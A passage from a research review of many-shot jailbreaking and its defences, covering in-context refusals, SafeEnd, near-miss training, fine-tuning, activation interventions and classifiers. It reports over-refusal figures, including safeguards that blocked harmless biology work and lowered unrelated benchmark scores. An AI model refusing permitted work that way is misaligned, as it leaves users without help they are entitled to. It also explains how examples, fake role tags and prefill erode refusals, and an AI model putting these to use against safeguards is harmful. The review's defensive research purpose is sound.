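The effect can also change during training. Dai and Patel tested OLMo after supervised fine-tuning and again after DPO. After fine-tuning, $\beta_2$ was +0.092, so 31 harmless examples would multiply the odds of compliance by about 1.4. After DPO, the effect was no longer detectable. The earlier version seems to have treated ordinary helpfulness as evidence that the assistant would help with anything, and preference training removed that link. This is only one model, but it means that a result about contrast may not hold for a model with different training, or even for a later version of the same model.

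Dai and Patel also came close to testing near misses. Most of their harmless requests came from general chat, but they repeated one experiment twice, once with harmless requests on safety-related subjects and once with harmful requests rewritten to ask for something innocent in the same sentence structure. The trends were the same with all three sources. Dai and Patel conclude that models respond to whether a request is harmful, not to its topic or style.

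This is weaker evidence about closeness than it looks. That experiment kept the total number of examples constant, so more harmful examples meant fewer harmless ones. Compliance would rise with the share of harmful examples whichever harmless requests the researchers used, and the similar trends could hide a moderate effect of closeness. The rewritten requests weren't negative examples, because the assistant answered them and nothing in the prompt marked them as outside the pattern. The automated judge checked only whether the model had refused, not whether its reply was harmful.

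### A test that would isolate near misses

Researchers could test near misses safely by replacing the refusal with a harmless trained habit. Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan (2024) used such a habit in *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem*, where they trained three small language models never to write the word "purple". The original models used it in 85% to 89% of their answers to questions that invited it. After DPO, none of them used it in answers to 285 new questions. Searching for the word gives an exact result, which avoids disagreements between judges over what counts as a harmful reply.

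The lower-case habit would suit a test of near misses better, because capitals can follow several natural rules. Researchers would first train a model to write only in lower case and check that it does so without examples. They would then include enough examples of capitalised place names to weaken the habit without removing it. If the model already used capitals almost all or none of the time, further examples would have little room to show an effect. Bigelow and colleagues considered this when choosing the traits for their tests.

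Every prompt would begin with the same place names. The researchers would then add one of five kinds of material, keeping its length and layout the same and, apart from the unrelated text, the number of examples too:

| Added material | Purpose |
|---|---|
| More capitalised place names | Measures the effect of further positives |
| People's names in lower case | Supplies near misses |
| Ordinary words in lower case | Supplies distant negatives |
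| People's names with capitals | Swaps the near misses' labels |
| Unrelated text | Measures the effect of length alone |

The most important comparison is between the near misses and the distant negatives. Bayes' rule predicts slightly fewer capitals on new place names after the near misses than after the distant negatives. If contrast changes the task, both kinds of negative should produce more capitals than the unrelated text does. There would be evidence that narrowing a rule can itself weaken a trained habit only if the near misses produced clearly more capitals than the distant negatives.

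The swapped labels would show whether the model uses the labels or is only primed by the names. In the earlier calculation, replacing "maria" with "Maria" raises the probability of a capital from 80% to 95% for the next place name, and from 8% to 90% for the next person's name.

The researchers would also need to score place names, people's names and ordinary words separately, because a model might start using more capitals everywhere. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) shows why separate scores are useful. It tested models that answer questions about pictures, and separated pictures that matched what the models had learned in training from pictures that contradicted it. With 16 examples in the prompt, a version of Qwen3-VL with 32 billion parameters improved by 15.1 points on the contradictory pictures and lost 1.6 on the others. If the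 examples had only taught it the answer format, it should have improved by similar amounts on both. Smaller models' gains were less selective and changed little when the labels were shuffled, so a small model might be a poor choice for testing near misses.

The model might also copy the treatment of the most similar example. *Contrast Matters* (2026) measures how much models copy labels from their context during training. Models trained with only similar examples in context copied more than models trained with contrasting ones. A comparable score would help show whether a model had used the near misses or only copied their treatment.

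The test could also examine mismatched generalisation. Researchers would train one version of the model to use lower case with examples from ordinary editing only, and another with examples from spelling exercises as well. If near misses weakened the habit only in the first version, gaps in training would be the likely cause. If they weakened it equally in both, narrowing of the rule would be a better explanation.

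Detecting a fall from 87% to 80% with reasonable reliability would take only about 440 test words for each kind of prompt, and fewer if the researchers compared log-probabilities for the same words across prompts.

A preference for lower case is not a refusal, and developers put far more effort into safety training than into any spelling habit. A second round could use a real refusal on a harmless subject, such as a timetable assistant trained to decline requests for recipes. The positive examples would show it giving soup recipes. The near misses would show it declining similar requests, such as one for a stew recipe, and the distant negatives would show it declining something unrelated to food. Arora and colleagues have already suppressed and revived harmless behaviours in small models trained on artificial text, but a pretrained assistant would better show how refusals behave in ordinary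 language.

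## Can refusals shown in the prompt restore the trained behaviour?

If examples of compliance make a trained refusal less likely, examples of refusal should make it more likely. A developer can therefore add examples to the prompt that show the assistant declining harmful requests.

Suppose a timetable assistant normally declines to give recipes, and the odds that it gives one are 1 to 1,000. If each example of it giving a recipe doubles those odds, 12 examples raise them to about 4 to 1. If each refusal demonstration halves them, three refusals then lower them to about 1 to 2. But each refusal cancels only one example of compliance, so a user with room for enough examples can overcome any fixed number of refusals. This calculation leaves out the position of the refusals, which matters a great deal in practice.

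### In-Context Defense

In *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2023) placed one or two refusals of randomly chosen harmful requests before the user's request, a method they called In-Context Defense. They tested it on GPT-4 and three small open models, all of which are now old.

The benefit varied by model and by attack. Against an attack that reused text developed on other models, two refusals in the prompt lowered the success rate from 60% to 4% on Vicuna-7B, but only from 35% to 21% on a Qwen model. Against an attack that kept rewriting the request, Vicuna's rate fell only from 59% to 48%.

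Wei and colleagues also tested attackers who could see the model's output probabilities and optimised their prompts with the refusals in the prompt. Adding two refusals lowered the average success rate on the three open models from 65% to 40% for one such attack and from 67% to 44% for another. These attacks were also stronger without any defence, so knowledge of the refusals may explain only part of their success.

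To explain the defence, the researchers treated the model as a mixture of a safe mode and a harmful mode, much as Zhang and colleagues later did. Under their assumptions, it is enough to show $k$ refusals, where

$$k \ge \frac{1}{\Delta}\left(\ln 2 + \ln\frac{1}{1-\lambda} + \ln\frac{1}{\epsilon}\right)$$

Here $\lambda$ is the weight of the harmful mode before the refusals, and $\Delta$ is the minimum each refusal adds to the log-odds of the safe mode. The term $\epsilon$ is the permitted gap between the expected harmfulness of the reply and that of the safe mode, on a scale from 0 to 1. If $\lambda$ is 1%, $\Delta$ is 2 and $\epsilon$ is 0.05, two refusals are enough. If harmful examples have already raised $\lambda$ to 99.9%, the formula gives six.

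The defence did weaken when harmful examples followed the refusals. The table shows the success rates on Vicuna-7B.

| Harmful examples | No refusals | One refusal | Two refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 2% | 1% |
| 5 | 45% | 38% | 36% |
| 10 | 87% | 59% | 56% |

Anil and colleagues found an even smaller effect in a much longer prompt. They put 20 refusals before 205 harmful examples, and Claude 2.0's rate of harmful replies to requests involving deception fell only from 61% to 54%. Wei and colleagues suggested that a developer could also put the refusals after the existing conversation, but they didn't report testing this.

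### SafeEnd and representation drift

SafeEnd puts a single refusal at the end of the prompt. Chen and colleagues based it on measurements of what many-shot jailbreaking does inside Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

A language model represents each token internally as a list of numbers. Chen and colleagues recorded these numbers at the last token of a harmful request, then plotted them along the two directions that captured most of the variation among ordinary harmful and harmless requests. The request fell among the harmful ones when one harmful example came before it. It moved steadily towards the harmless ones with two, four and eight examples, and was entirely on their side with 16. Chen and colleagues call this shift representation drift.

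Separate evidence of drift comes from conversations that escalate gradually. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) examined how the number of turns affects a model's representation of the same text. According to *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026), that study found that Llama-3-8B-Instruct's representation of its own final reply moved towards the harmless region as turns accumulated. Compressing the conversation into one turn gave similar representations, so the content seems to matter more than the number of turns.

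Drift doesn't necessarily mean compliance, however. Qwen's representations were entirely on the harmless side after 16 examples, yet Chen and colleagues report a success rate of only 22.0% on that model after 32. They also don't report a control with harmless examples, so some of the drift could come from the length or layout of the prompt.

Chen and colleagues explain the drift with the gradient-descent account, in which examples in a prompt act like a small training set. They approximate the change in the request's representation, $Z(x)$, as

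$$\Delta Z(x) \approx -\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \nabla_\theta Z(x)\,\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_i$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_i$ is the model's error in predicting the harmful reply in example $i$, $\theta$ is the model's weights and $\eta$ is a step size. Each term in the sum is how far, and in what direction, a small training step on that example would move the representation. On this view, a many-shot prompt temporarily does what harmful fine-tuning would do, and a refusal moves the representation back.

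The formula doesn't explain why the drift grows, though. It divides by $N$, so it gives the average push from the examples instead of their total. If each example pushes by one unit, the average is one unit whether there is one example or 16. The drift would grow only if the step size grew too. Chen and colleagues also report no comparison with a model fine-tuned on the harmful examples, which would have been a more direct test.

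### How well SafeEnd worked

SafeEnd adds the same harmful request and refusal after every user request. It needs no further training and no access to the model's weights. Chen and colleagues tested it against plain many-shot jailbreaking, the variant with negative demonstrations and affirmations, and two attacks carried out over a longer conversation.

Across these four attacks and two sets of harmful requests, the reported average success rate fell from 76.7% to 2.8% on Llama and from 45.2% to 1.9% on Qwen. The individual results for Llama actually average 2.3%. On GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, SafeEnd reduced the already low success rates of the two many-shot attacks to between 4% and 5%. The success rates of the conversational attacks fell to exactly 0% on all four models, even for one that had succeeded every time on GPT-4o.

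The paper's table and text disagree about the number of harmful examples, which affects these results too. If the text is right, Qwen's rate at 32 examples was 22.0% before SafeEnd was applied, not 39.5%. For Llama, the text gives the undefended rate of 63.5% at 64 examples instead of 32. Chen and colleagues report that the defence kept attack success rates at about 4% or less as prompts grew from 32 to 256 examples.

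The side effects were small. None of the four models lost more than 0.7 points on any of the seven general and long-context benchmarks, and Llama's average went from 33.9 to 33.6. Llama's over-refusal rate rose from 9.0% to 9.2% on one test and from 8.0% to 8.4% on the other. Qwen's rose from 19.3% to 19.7% and from 1.6% to 3.2%. MUSE, a defence that fine-tunes the model, raised Llama's rates on the same tests to 28.0% and 17.0%.

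### Is it the refusal or its position?

Chen and colleagues also put the refusal at different positions in Llama's prompt. The table shows how often plain many-shot jailbreaking succeeded on each of the two sets of requests.

| Position of the refusal | HarmBench | AdvBench |
|---|---|---|
| No refusal | 63.5% | 74.8% |
| Start | 58.0% | 69.0% |
| Middle | 42.5% | 51.2% |
| End, after the request | 4.2% | 4.5% |

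The researchers argue that one refusal can outweigh many harmful examples because safety training makes the model respond unusually strongly to refusals. But the same refusal had very little effect when placed at the start of the prompt. They also tested In-Context Defense with ten refusals, which did only slightly better, with an attack success rate of 55.0% on HarmBench.

Their formula for the defence doesn't predict this pattern either. It adds the effect of the refusal to the effect of the harmful examples, so it gives the same result whatever order they appear in.

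A more basic problem is that, in these models, a token's representation depends only on that token and the ones before it, so a refusal placed after the request can't change the request's representation. A refusal could change it only from the start or the middle, where it worked worst. A refusal after the request may still affect the reply's representation, but Chen and colleagues don't report measuring any representation with the refusal in place.

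Recency fits the results better. The refusal lowered the log-odds of success on HarmBench by 0.23 at the start, 0.86 in the middle and 3.68 at the end. Suppose each example after the refusal reduces its influence by the same proportion, much as Gupta and colleagues' models discounted earlier coin flips. The results for the start and the end then imply a drop of 0.92 in the middle, or a success rate of 41%, compared with the measured 42.5%. On AdvBench, the same method predicts 50%, and the measured rate was 51.2%.

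This is a close match, but it rests on only three positions. The match would also require influence to shrink by about 8% per example if there were 32 examples. If harmful examples lost influence that quickly too, adding more of them would make little difference after the first few dozen. Yet the success rate on Qwen nearly doubled between 32 and 256 examples. Simple recency therefore can't explain all the results, unless it affects the two models or the two kinds of example differently.

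*Where to show Demos in Your Prompt* (Cobbina and Zhou, 2025) tested ten open models on harmless tasks, moving the same block of five examples to different parts of the prompt. Examples generally worked best at the start. Moving them to the end, after the question, changed over 30% of answers in question-answering tasks without improving accuracy. Exceptions included Llama 3 70B on school maths problems, where the examples improved 88% of answers when placed at the end and 21.5% when placed at the start.

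These prompts show that text after the question can disrupt an answer even when that text is not a refusal. They contained no opposing examples, so they don't show which of two conflicting patterns a model would follow. Anil and colleagues had similarly good results without refusal demonstrations. They placed a written warning before and after the many-shot prompt, which reduced the attack's success rate on deception requests from 61% to 2%.

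SafeEnd might also work simply because the model responds to the refused request instead of the user's. The benchmark scores are evidence against this, since a model that ignored the user's question would also have failed the maths problems. These scores are somewhat surprising given how much Cobbina and Zhou's models changed their answers.

Two comparisons would help separate these explanations. Researchers could put the refusal after the last harmful example but before the user's request, so that it is recent without coming between the request and the reply. They could also put a harmless question and answer at the end. If that worked nearly as well as the refusal, the content of the refusal would matter less than its position.

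Neither comparison would show whether SafeEnd can withstand an attacker who knows about it. Chen and colleagues used attacks that adapt during a conversation, but they don't report showing the attacker the fixed refusal and letting them plan around it, and they leave stronger adaptive attackers to future work. In-Context Defense still let through at least 40% of the optimised attacks on average, so the low attack success rates against SafeEnd may not hold against an informed attacker.

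### Adding examples to written instructions

Developers usually combine examples with written instructions. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested two kinds of instruction in *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks*. A role instruction described the model as a safe and helpful assistant, and a task instruction told it that its task was to give safe and helpful replies. Both also told it to refuse harmful requests.

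The researchers then added either three refusals or three ordinary questions with helpful answers, and tried six jailbreaks that don't rely on many examples. The table shows the percentage of replies to AdvBench requests that an automated judge considered safe.

| Model | Role | Role and refusals | Task | Task and refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu-Embedded-7B | 94.9% | 98.8% | 96.0% | 92.6% |
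| Qwen3-8B | 98.8% | 96.9% | 93.1% | 82.4% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 95.5% | 97.7% | 92.7% | 92.8% |
| Qwen-7B-Chat | 94.6% | 99.1% | 96.5% | 82.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning mode | 90.8% | 77.6% | 77.4% | 61.5% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that examples strengthen role instructions and weaken task instructions. They report that showing refusals in the prompt changed the share of safe replies by an average of +2.2 points with the role instruction and −8.7 with the task instruction. But the first average leaves out the reasoning model, which the second includes. With all five models, the average change with the role instruction is −0.9.

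For ordinary questions, too, a reported average doesn't match the individual results. Wang and colleagues report an average change of +2.0 points for the role instruction, but the results for all five models average only +0.1. They report an average change of −6.6 points for the task instruction. The largest single change was a fall of 21.2 points, when Qwen-7B-Chat received the task instruction and ordinary questions.

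Across all four datasets, the average effect of the refusal examples was −0.9 points with the role instruction and −4.0 with the task instruction. Both effects varied by more than five points from case to case. The examples therefore didn't reliably help the role instruction, and they tended to hurt the task instruction more.

The proposed explanation for the role instruction is Bayesian. The instruction favours the hypothesis that the model is a safe assistant, and refusals in the prompt raise the posterior probability of that hypothesis because they are more likely if it is true. This is a reasonable explanation of why refusals might help, but it should apply just as well to the task instruction.

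For the task instruction, Wang and colleagues instead suggest that examples draw attention away from it. If a model attended equally to every token, a 30-token instruction would receive only a fifth of the attention in a prompt with 120 tokens of examples. The same would be true of a role instruction of similar length. Neither mechanism explains the difference between the two instructions, and the researchers acknowledge that they have not confirmed either one by looking inside the models. They also tested only one wording of each instruction, so the difference may come from the wording rather than from whether the instruction gives a role or a task.

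### Choosing refusals that match the request

In all these experiments, the example refusals stayed the same whatever the user asked. In *Scalable Defense against In-the-wild Jailbreaking Attacks with Safety Context Retrieval*, a different group, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), chose them for each request. Their system stores 50,000 harmful requests with refusals, finds the ones most similar to the user's request, and puts up to four of them in the prompt. When developers discover a new kind of attack, they can add refusals of it without retraining the model.

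In tests on small Llama, Qwen and Mistral models, prompts with 50 harmful examples had an average success rate of 45.4% with no defence, 20.3% with fixed refusals and 7.4% with retrieved refusals. A written safety reminder without examples reduced the rate to 21.3%, so the fixed refusals were hardly better than the reminder.

They also treated three other attacks as new and added 100 refused examples of each to the store. Retrieved refusals reduced the average success rates from 13.3% to 0%, from 53.4% to 20.4% and from 58.3% to 9.7%. Fixed refusals reduced them to 1.7%, 40.8% and 20.3%, but on one of these attacks they raised Qwen's rate from 42.9% to 48.0%.

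For two of the attacks, 8 to 16 stored examples were enough for the system to find a match almost every time. However, the test prompts used the same kinds of attack as the stored examples. The results therefore show that developers can respond quickly to an attack they have already identified, but they don't show that the system will recognise a new one.

The wording around the examples may also have helped. The prompt includes an instruction to answer safely before the refusals and again just before the user's request. It also labels the refusals "examples of what you should not do", although they show the behaviour the developer wants. Taken literally, that label makes them negative examples, which the model should not imitate. The models still refused more often, perhaps because they interpreted the label as referring to the harmful requests or because the other instructions outweighed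 it.

Retrieval could also make the model refuse harmless requests. The store contains only refusals, so a harmless question that resembles a harmful one will retrieve refusals of the harmful questions closest to it. Nothing in the prompt then shows which similar questions should be answered. The researchers report little change in average performance on maths and general knowledge and a higher average on coding, but they don't report testing for over-refusal on questions that only look harmful.

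Pairing each retrieved refusal with a near miss could help. The near miss would be a similar but harmless request that the assistant answers, like the edited requests that Neuwinger and colleagues used in training. For the timetable assistant, a declined request for a soup recipe might appear beside an answered question about when the dining car serves soup. The pair would show that the assistant declines requests for recipes, not every question that mentions food.

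## Can training and filtering close the route without damaging in-context learning?

A refusal demonstration protects a model only in the prompt that contains it. Developers can instead train the model to refuse harmful requests in every prompt, or add external filters. Either way, the model or the filter has to distinguish harmful requests from similar harmless ones.

Safety training has to teach a model the concept "requests to refuse". Harmful requests are positive examples of this concept, and harmless requests that look harmful are near misses. A model that learns only from refusals may learn too broad a concept, because nothing in its training contradicts it. Ordinary conversations help less than near misses because they are distant negatives. Training on a request for a soup recipe, for example, doesn't teach the model whether to help someone kill a frozen computer program.

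Two widely used tests of over-refusal consist largely of near misses. XSTest, by Röttger and colleagues, contains 250 harmless requests, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a running program), and 200 harmful ones, so that a model can't get a perfect score by answering everything. OR-Bench, by Cui and colleagues, contains 80,000 harmless requests that look harmful. Its OR-Bench-Hard subset contains about 1,300 that models often refuse.

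### What near misses add to safety training

In *Refusal Tokens*, Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of adding near misses to refusal training. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on ordinary conversations and about 10,000 refusals of requests that were unsafe, incomplete or impossible to answer. For another version, they added about 1,000 near misses with proper answers. They tested each version on 1,000 requests that it should refuse and 379 near misses.

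| Training data | Unsafe requests refused | Near misses refused |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conversations | 55.2% | 1.3% |
| Conversations and refusals | 99.2% | 31.8% |
| Conversations, refusals and near misses | 99.2% | 18.2% |

Training on the near misses prevented over 40% of the wrongful refusals, and the model refused just as many unsafe requests as before. All three versions had trained on the ordinary conversations, so those were not enough to teach the model where to stop refusing. The model did slightly worse on incomplete requests, refusing 86.6% of them, down from 92.4%. The near misses in the test came from the same collection as those in training, which probably made them easier.

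A second experiment used a single harmless kind of refusal. Jain and colleagues trained a model to decline questions about events after its training data ended. After training on about 2,000 of these refusals, the model also refused about 15% of ordinary trivia questions, compared with almost none before. Adding an equal number of near misses, which were answerable questions about earlier events, prevented this.

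The researchers also trained models to begin each reply with a marker for either a refusal or an answer. A developer can then make the model refuse whenever the refusal marker's probability exceeds a chosen threshold, and can change the threshold without retraining. With near misses in the training data, the marker alone reduced wrongful refusals to 13.3%. A threshold of 10% raised refusals of unsafe requests from 99.5% to 100%, but raised wrongful refusals to 22.8%.

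These tests didn't involve people trying to get around the refusals, and near misses may offer a worse trade-off when they do. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the Safety-Utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning*, trained models on STAR-1, an existing safety dataset, with and without its harmless requests. For Qwen3-8B, including them lowered average over-refusal from 18.9% to 15.2%, but the average share of safe replies also fell, from 91.2% to 84.7%. That share stayed at 100% on two sets of direct harmful requests but fell from 78.1% to 62.1% on WildJailbreak, which disguises its harmful requests. This may be because the model learned to give alarming requests the benefit of the doubt, including harmful ones.

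Wang and colleagues' method avoided most of this loss. Their model learns when to look up written safety rules as it reasons. They first fine-tuned it on examples of good lookups, then used reinforcement learning with harmful requests from one dataset and harmless look-alikes from OR-Bench. A safe reply to a harmful request earned 1.5 points. A safe reply to a look-alike earned 0.5, plus another 1.0 if it answered the request. On an even mix of the two, a model would average 1.0 point by refusing everything, 0.75 by answering everything, and the maximum of 1.5 only by telling them apart.

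The table gives the results for Qwen3-8B. The last column is the average for the four tests of over-refusal other than OR-Bench-Hard, including XSTest.

| Version | Safe replies | OR-Bench-Hard refused | Other harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.9% | 15.1% | 2.6% |
| Rule lookup, no training | 96.6% | 71.7% | 10.5% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 97.2% | 43.8% | 7.8% |
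| After reinforcement learning | 99.0% | 5.2% | 4.1% |

Giving the untrained model access to the rules made it much safer, but it refused most of OR-Bench-Hard. Wang and colleagues noticed that models with detailed rules in the prompt tended to match innocent requests to prohibited categories that didn't apply. Training corrected this. The final model refused fewer harmless requests than the original on OR-Bench-Hard, which comes from the same collection as its training data, but slightly more on the other four tests. The smaller and larger Qwen3 models followed the same pattern. Safe replies rose by 30 points and over-refusal by 1.5 points, which is still a good trade-off.

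### Training against many-shot prompts

A model that can identify harmful requests may still comply with them after enough examples of compliance. Anil and colleagues therefore fine-tuned a model against the attack, using harmless replies to prompts with up to ten harmful examples, then tested it with up to 30. As with ordinary safety training, the power law's intercept rose but the exponent hardly changed, so a long enough prompt could still overcome the training. Reinforcement learning on a smaller version of Claude 2.0 had the same effect. Changing the share of many-shot prompts in the training mix, up to half, made no real difference.

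Ackerman and Panickssery had more success with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They combined fine-tuning with input sanitising, which here means removing role tags from the user's text. Role tags mark which text came from the user and which from the assistant, so users who can insert them can make invented replies look like the assistant's own. A developer who hosts the model can strip these tags, but an attacker can still imitate a conversation with made-up ones.

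The fine-tuning used about 4,000 examples. Some contained a long run of bad behaviour, either answers to harmful questions or insults in reply to harmless ones, followed by a proper final reply. Half of these used real role tags and half used made-up ones. The other examples were ordinary conversations and number sequences whose pattern the model had to continue, so it was not trained only to break patterns.

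Ackerman and Panickssery tested the result on three sets of harmful requests and one of insults. The first harmful set and the insults came from the same sources as the training data. Two language models judged whether each reply was appropriate, and the table shows the average of the shares they approved. The prompts contained 48 examples, or 28 for the third harmful set.

| Test | Original model | Tags removed | Fine-tuned | Both |
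|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful set 1 | 55% | 99% | 98% | 97.5% |
| Harmful set 2 | 71% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Harmful set 3 | 78.5% | 100% | 96% | 99.5% |
| Insults | 3.5% | 36.5% | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Either defence alone was enough for the harmful requests, but only fine-tuning worked against the insults. The researchers suspect that removing the tags worked so well because a model this small couldn't make sense of made-up tags. Larger models may have less trouble with them. Anil and colleagues found that changing the role tags on Claude 2.0 shifted the intercept but barely changed the slope, and did not weaken the attack.

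Each slope in the next table is the change in the logarithm of the bad reply's negative log-probability each time the number of examples doubles. A negative slope means that more examples make the bad reply more likely, and a slope of zero means that they make no difference.

| Test | Tags removed | Fine-tuned | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful set 1 | −0.022 | −0.011 | −0.013 |
| Harmful set 2 | −0.003 | +0.010 | +0.003 |
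| Harmful set 3 | −0.007 | +0.002 | +0.001 |
| Insults | −0.013 | +0.001 | +0.005 |

Removing the tags flattened the slope significantly for the harmful requests but not for the insults. Fine-tuning eliminated the downward slope in three of the four tests. Surprisingly, the exception was the first harmful set, which shares its source with the training data. Ackerman and Panickssery estimate that the fine-tuned model would begin to give way on that set at about 256 examples, or 32,000 tokens. A prompt of that length would fit in the context window of Llama 3.1, which Meta built to handle about 128,000 tokens. Ackerman and Panickssery give the window as 8,192 tokens, and so dismiss the prompt as four times its length.

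The two studies may also disagree less than they seem to. Anil and colleagues trained on up to ten examples and tested on up to three times as many. Ackerman and Panickssery trained on up to 49 harmful examples or 65 insults and tested on no more than 48. They showed that training can flatten the slope within the range it covers, but they didn't test whether the resistance extends to longer prompts, where Anil and colleagues' training fell short. They attribute their result to the made-up role tags in their training data, and report that without those tags the resistance did not generalise beyond the training set.

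They also tried two other methods and abandoned both. In the first, they trained the model to predict the bad replies in the made-up conversations, hoping it would learn to tell a false assistant from itself. This flattened the slopes very well, but they considered it too dangerous because the model might also learn the bad behaviour. In Enkhbayar's experiment with insecure code, warnings did little to stop a model learning the code they surrounded, which suggests the caution was reasonable. In the second, they adjusted the model's internal activity to mark who had written each piece of text, but the adjustment was either too weak to help or strong enough to disrupt the ordinary use of context.

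### What happened to the model's other abilities

Ackerman and Panickssery tested whether the fine-tuned model could still learn from its prompt by giving it a puzzle without instructions. Each example paired a string of 16 ones and zeros with a string of 16 "odds" and "evens", and the model had to work out the rule from 1 to 64 examples. The fine-tuned model did essentially as well as the original.

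They found little damage elsewhere. The fine-tuned model mistakenly refused significantly fewer of 200 requests from OR-Bench-Hard than the original did, and it refused at least as many of 200 harmful requests. It scored 7.73 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, against 7.85 for the original, a difference well within the margin of error.

The clearest drawback was in long, ordinary conversations, where the judges compared replies side by side and preferred the original model's in 52% to 59% of cases and the fine-tuned model's in 18% to 23%. Neither model's replies were inappropriate, but the fine-tuned model's had fewer explanations and lists. The researchers attribute this to a training set with too little variety and expect the problem to shrink if developers include the method in full-scale safety training.

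### Changing the prompt or the model's activity

Filtering can be done without changing the weights. The simplest kind adds something to the prompt. Anil and colleagues added written warnings, which cut the attack success rate from 61% to 2%. Shorter prompts gave similar results. The researchers were testing whether any such defence could work, and left its effect on ordinary requests for later study. A more recent defence of this type, Chen and colleagues' SafeEnd, adds a single refusal at the end of the prompt.

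Position matters for written instructions too. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) tested defences against four single-turn jailbreaks while padding the context to different lengths. In short contexts, safety instructions in the system prompt worked about as well as direct changes to the model's activity. In long contexts, they did worse than no instructions. Small adjustments to the model's activity at every token kept working, perhaps because, unlike a system prompt, they don't get farther away as the context grows. But adjustments derived from an unrelated control text made the model less safe at every length, so their content matters a good deal. The test also provides little evidence about many-shot jailbreaking, in which the surrounding text actively favours compliance.

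A different approach intervenes only when the model's behaviour looks unusual. Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TERM*, measure how widely a model spreads its attention while it writes a reply, and compare this with the spread at the end of the prompt. If attention stays unusually diffuse, a running score $C_t$ rises from 0 towards 1. Each layer of a transformer adds an update to its representation of the text, and TERM multiplies the recent updates of one layer by

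$$\omega_t = \text{clip}(1 - \beta C_t,\,-1,\,1)$$

The clip function keeps the result between −1 and 1, and $\beta$ sets the sensitivity. If $\beta$ is 2, a score of 0.1 shrinks the update to 80% of its size, and a score of 0.6 reverses the update and shrinks it to 20%.

On two of the three main models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, TERM stopped an average of 97.0% and 98.4% of attacks from seven families. Dang and colleagues also report that it caused less over-refusal than seven rival defences on XSTest and a similar test, with only a modest slowdown. They designed it without a fixed "harmful" direction because different attacks occupied different regions of a model's internal activity, and some overlapped with XSTest's harmless requests. Many-shot prompts could still be difficult for TERM because its baseline comes from the prompt itself. A prompt that had already changed how the model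 spreads its attention would also change that baseline.

### Classifiers

A classifier judges whether a request or a reply is harmful. It can be a separate model or a small component that reads the main model's activity. Classifiers have an advantage against many-shot jailbreaking because they only have to decide whether the text is harmful. They can therefore treat examples that would sway the main model as evidence of an attack, and a longer prompt contains more of that evidence. An output classifier can also catch a harmful reply regardless of what produced it.

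Early in 2025, Anthropic reported that classifiers checking both input and output reduced the success rate of 10,000 artificial jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. The classifiers also raised refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and compute use by 23.7%. In January 2026, the company described a newer system in which a classifier that needs little compute screens every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a classifier that needs more. This system refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic and used one fortieth as much compute as a single classifier reading each full exchange.

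Such small percentages matter because most requests are harmless. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful and a classifier catches 99% of those. Out of a million requests, it blocks 99 harmful ones. If it also blocks 0.38% of the harmless ones, it refuses about 3,800 harmless requests, and at 0.05% it refuses about 500. Many of these are likely to be near misses, so people whose legitimate work resembles misuse would be refused at a far higher rate than the average over all traffic.

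Anthropic faced this problem in 2026 with Claude Fable 5. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that a new classifier blocked the jailbreak that had led to US export controls on the model in over 99% of cases. That figure covers one known technique, so it doesn't show how well the classifier handles new ones. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by August, Anthropic had cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false positives, while still blocking areas such as virology and toxicology. The size of the cut suggests that the original safeguards blocked a lot of harmless biology.

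Because Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards, comparing them gives a rough estimate of how much the stricter safeguards reduce performance. The blog post *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) points to a footnote in Anthropic's results for version 5.1. Fable scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, because of cybersecurity safeguards, even though the tasks had nothing to do with cybersecurity. When the safeguards flag a request, they pass it to an older model instead of refusing it. In Anthropic's own tests, paddo notes, every successful attack ran on that fallback model. A classifier can therefore keep an attack away from the stronger model while the weaker one remains exposed to it.

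### Where current models stand

Current models generally resist jailbreaks much better than those of 2024. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In its safety overview for Astra, OpenAI also reports safer replies to harmful requests and fewer unnecessary refusals of harmless ones. The drop in unrefused jailbreaks from 41% to 8.5% is a large improvement, but an attacker can try repeatedly. If attempts were independent, at least one in a set of ten would get past the refusal training 59% of the time. Further protection is therefore important, and classifiers, some of which read the model's internal activity, provide it.

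Anthropic's results for Claude Sonnet 5 are more mixed. In the system card released with the model, Anthropic reports that Sonnet 5 refuses malicious cybersecurity requests in coding sessions much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refuses more harmless ones. Despite its more reliable refusals, Sonnet 5 was slightly more susceptible to harmful system prompts and to prefill, in which someone else writes the start of the model's reply. In both cases, as in many-shot jailbreaking, the attacker controls the context around the request.

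None of these figures covers prompts with many examples separately. OpenAI's 91.5% covers a whole set of jailbreaks, and Anthropic's measures for Sonnet 5 concern other ways of manipulating the context. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards that allow the company to offer Claude Fable 5.2, its latest model, to everyone. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) goes through the system card section by section. The headings include safeguards, harmlessness and prompt injection (hidden instructions in material the model reads), but not many-shot or long-context jailbreaks, though such results could appear under the broader headings.

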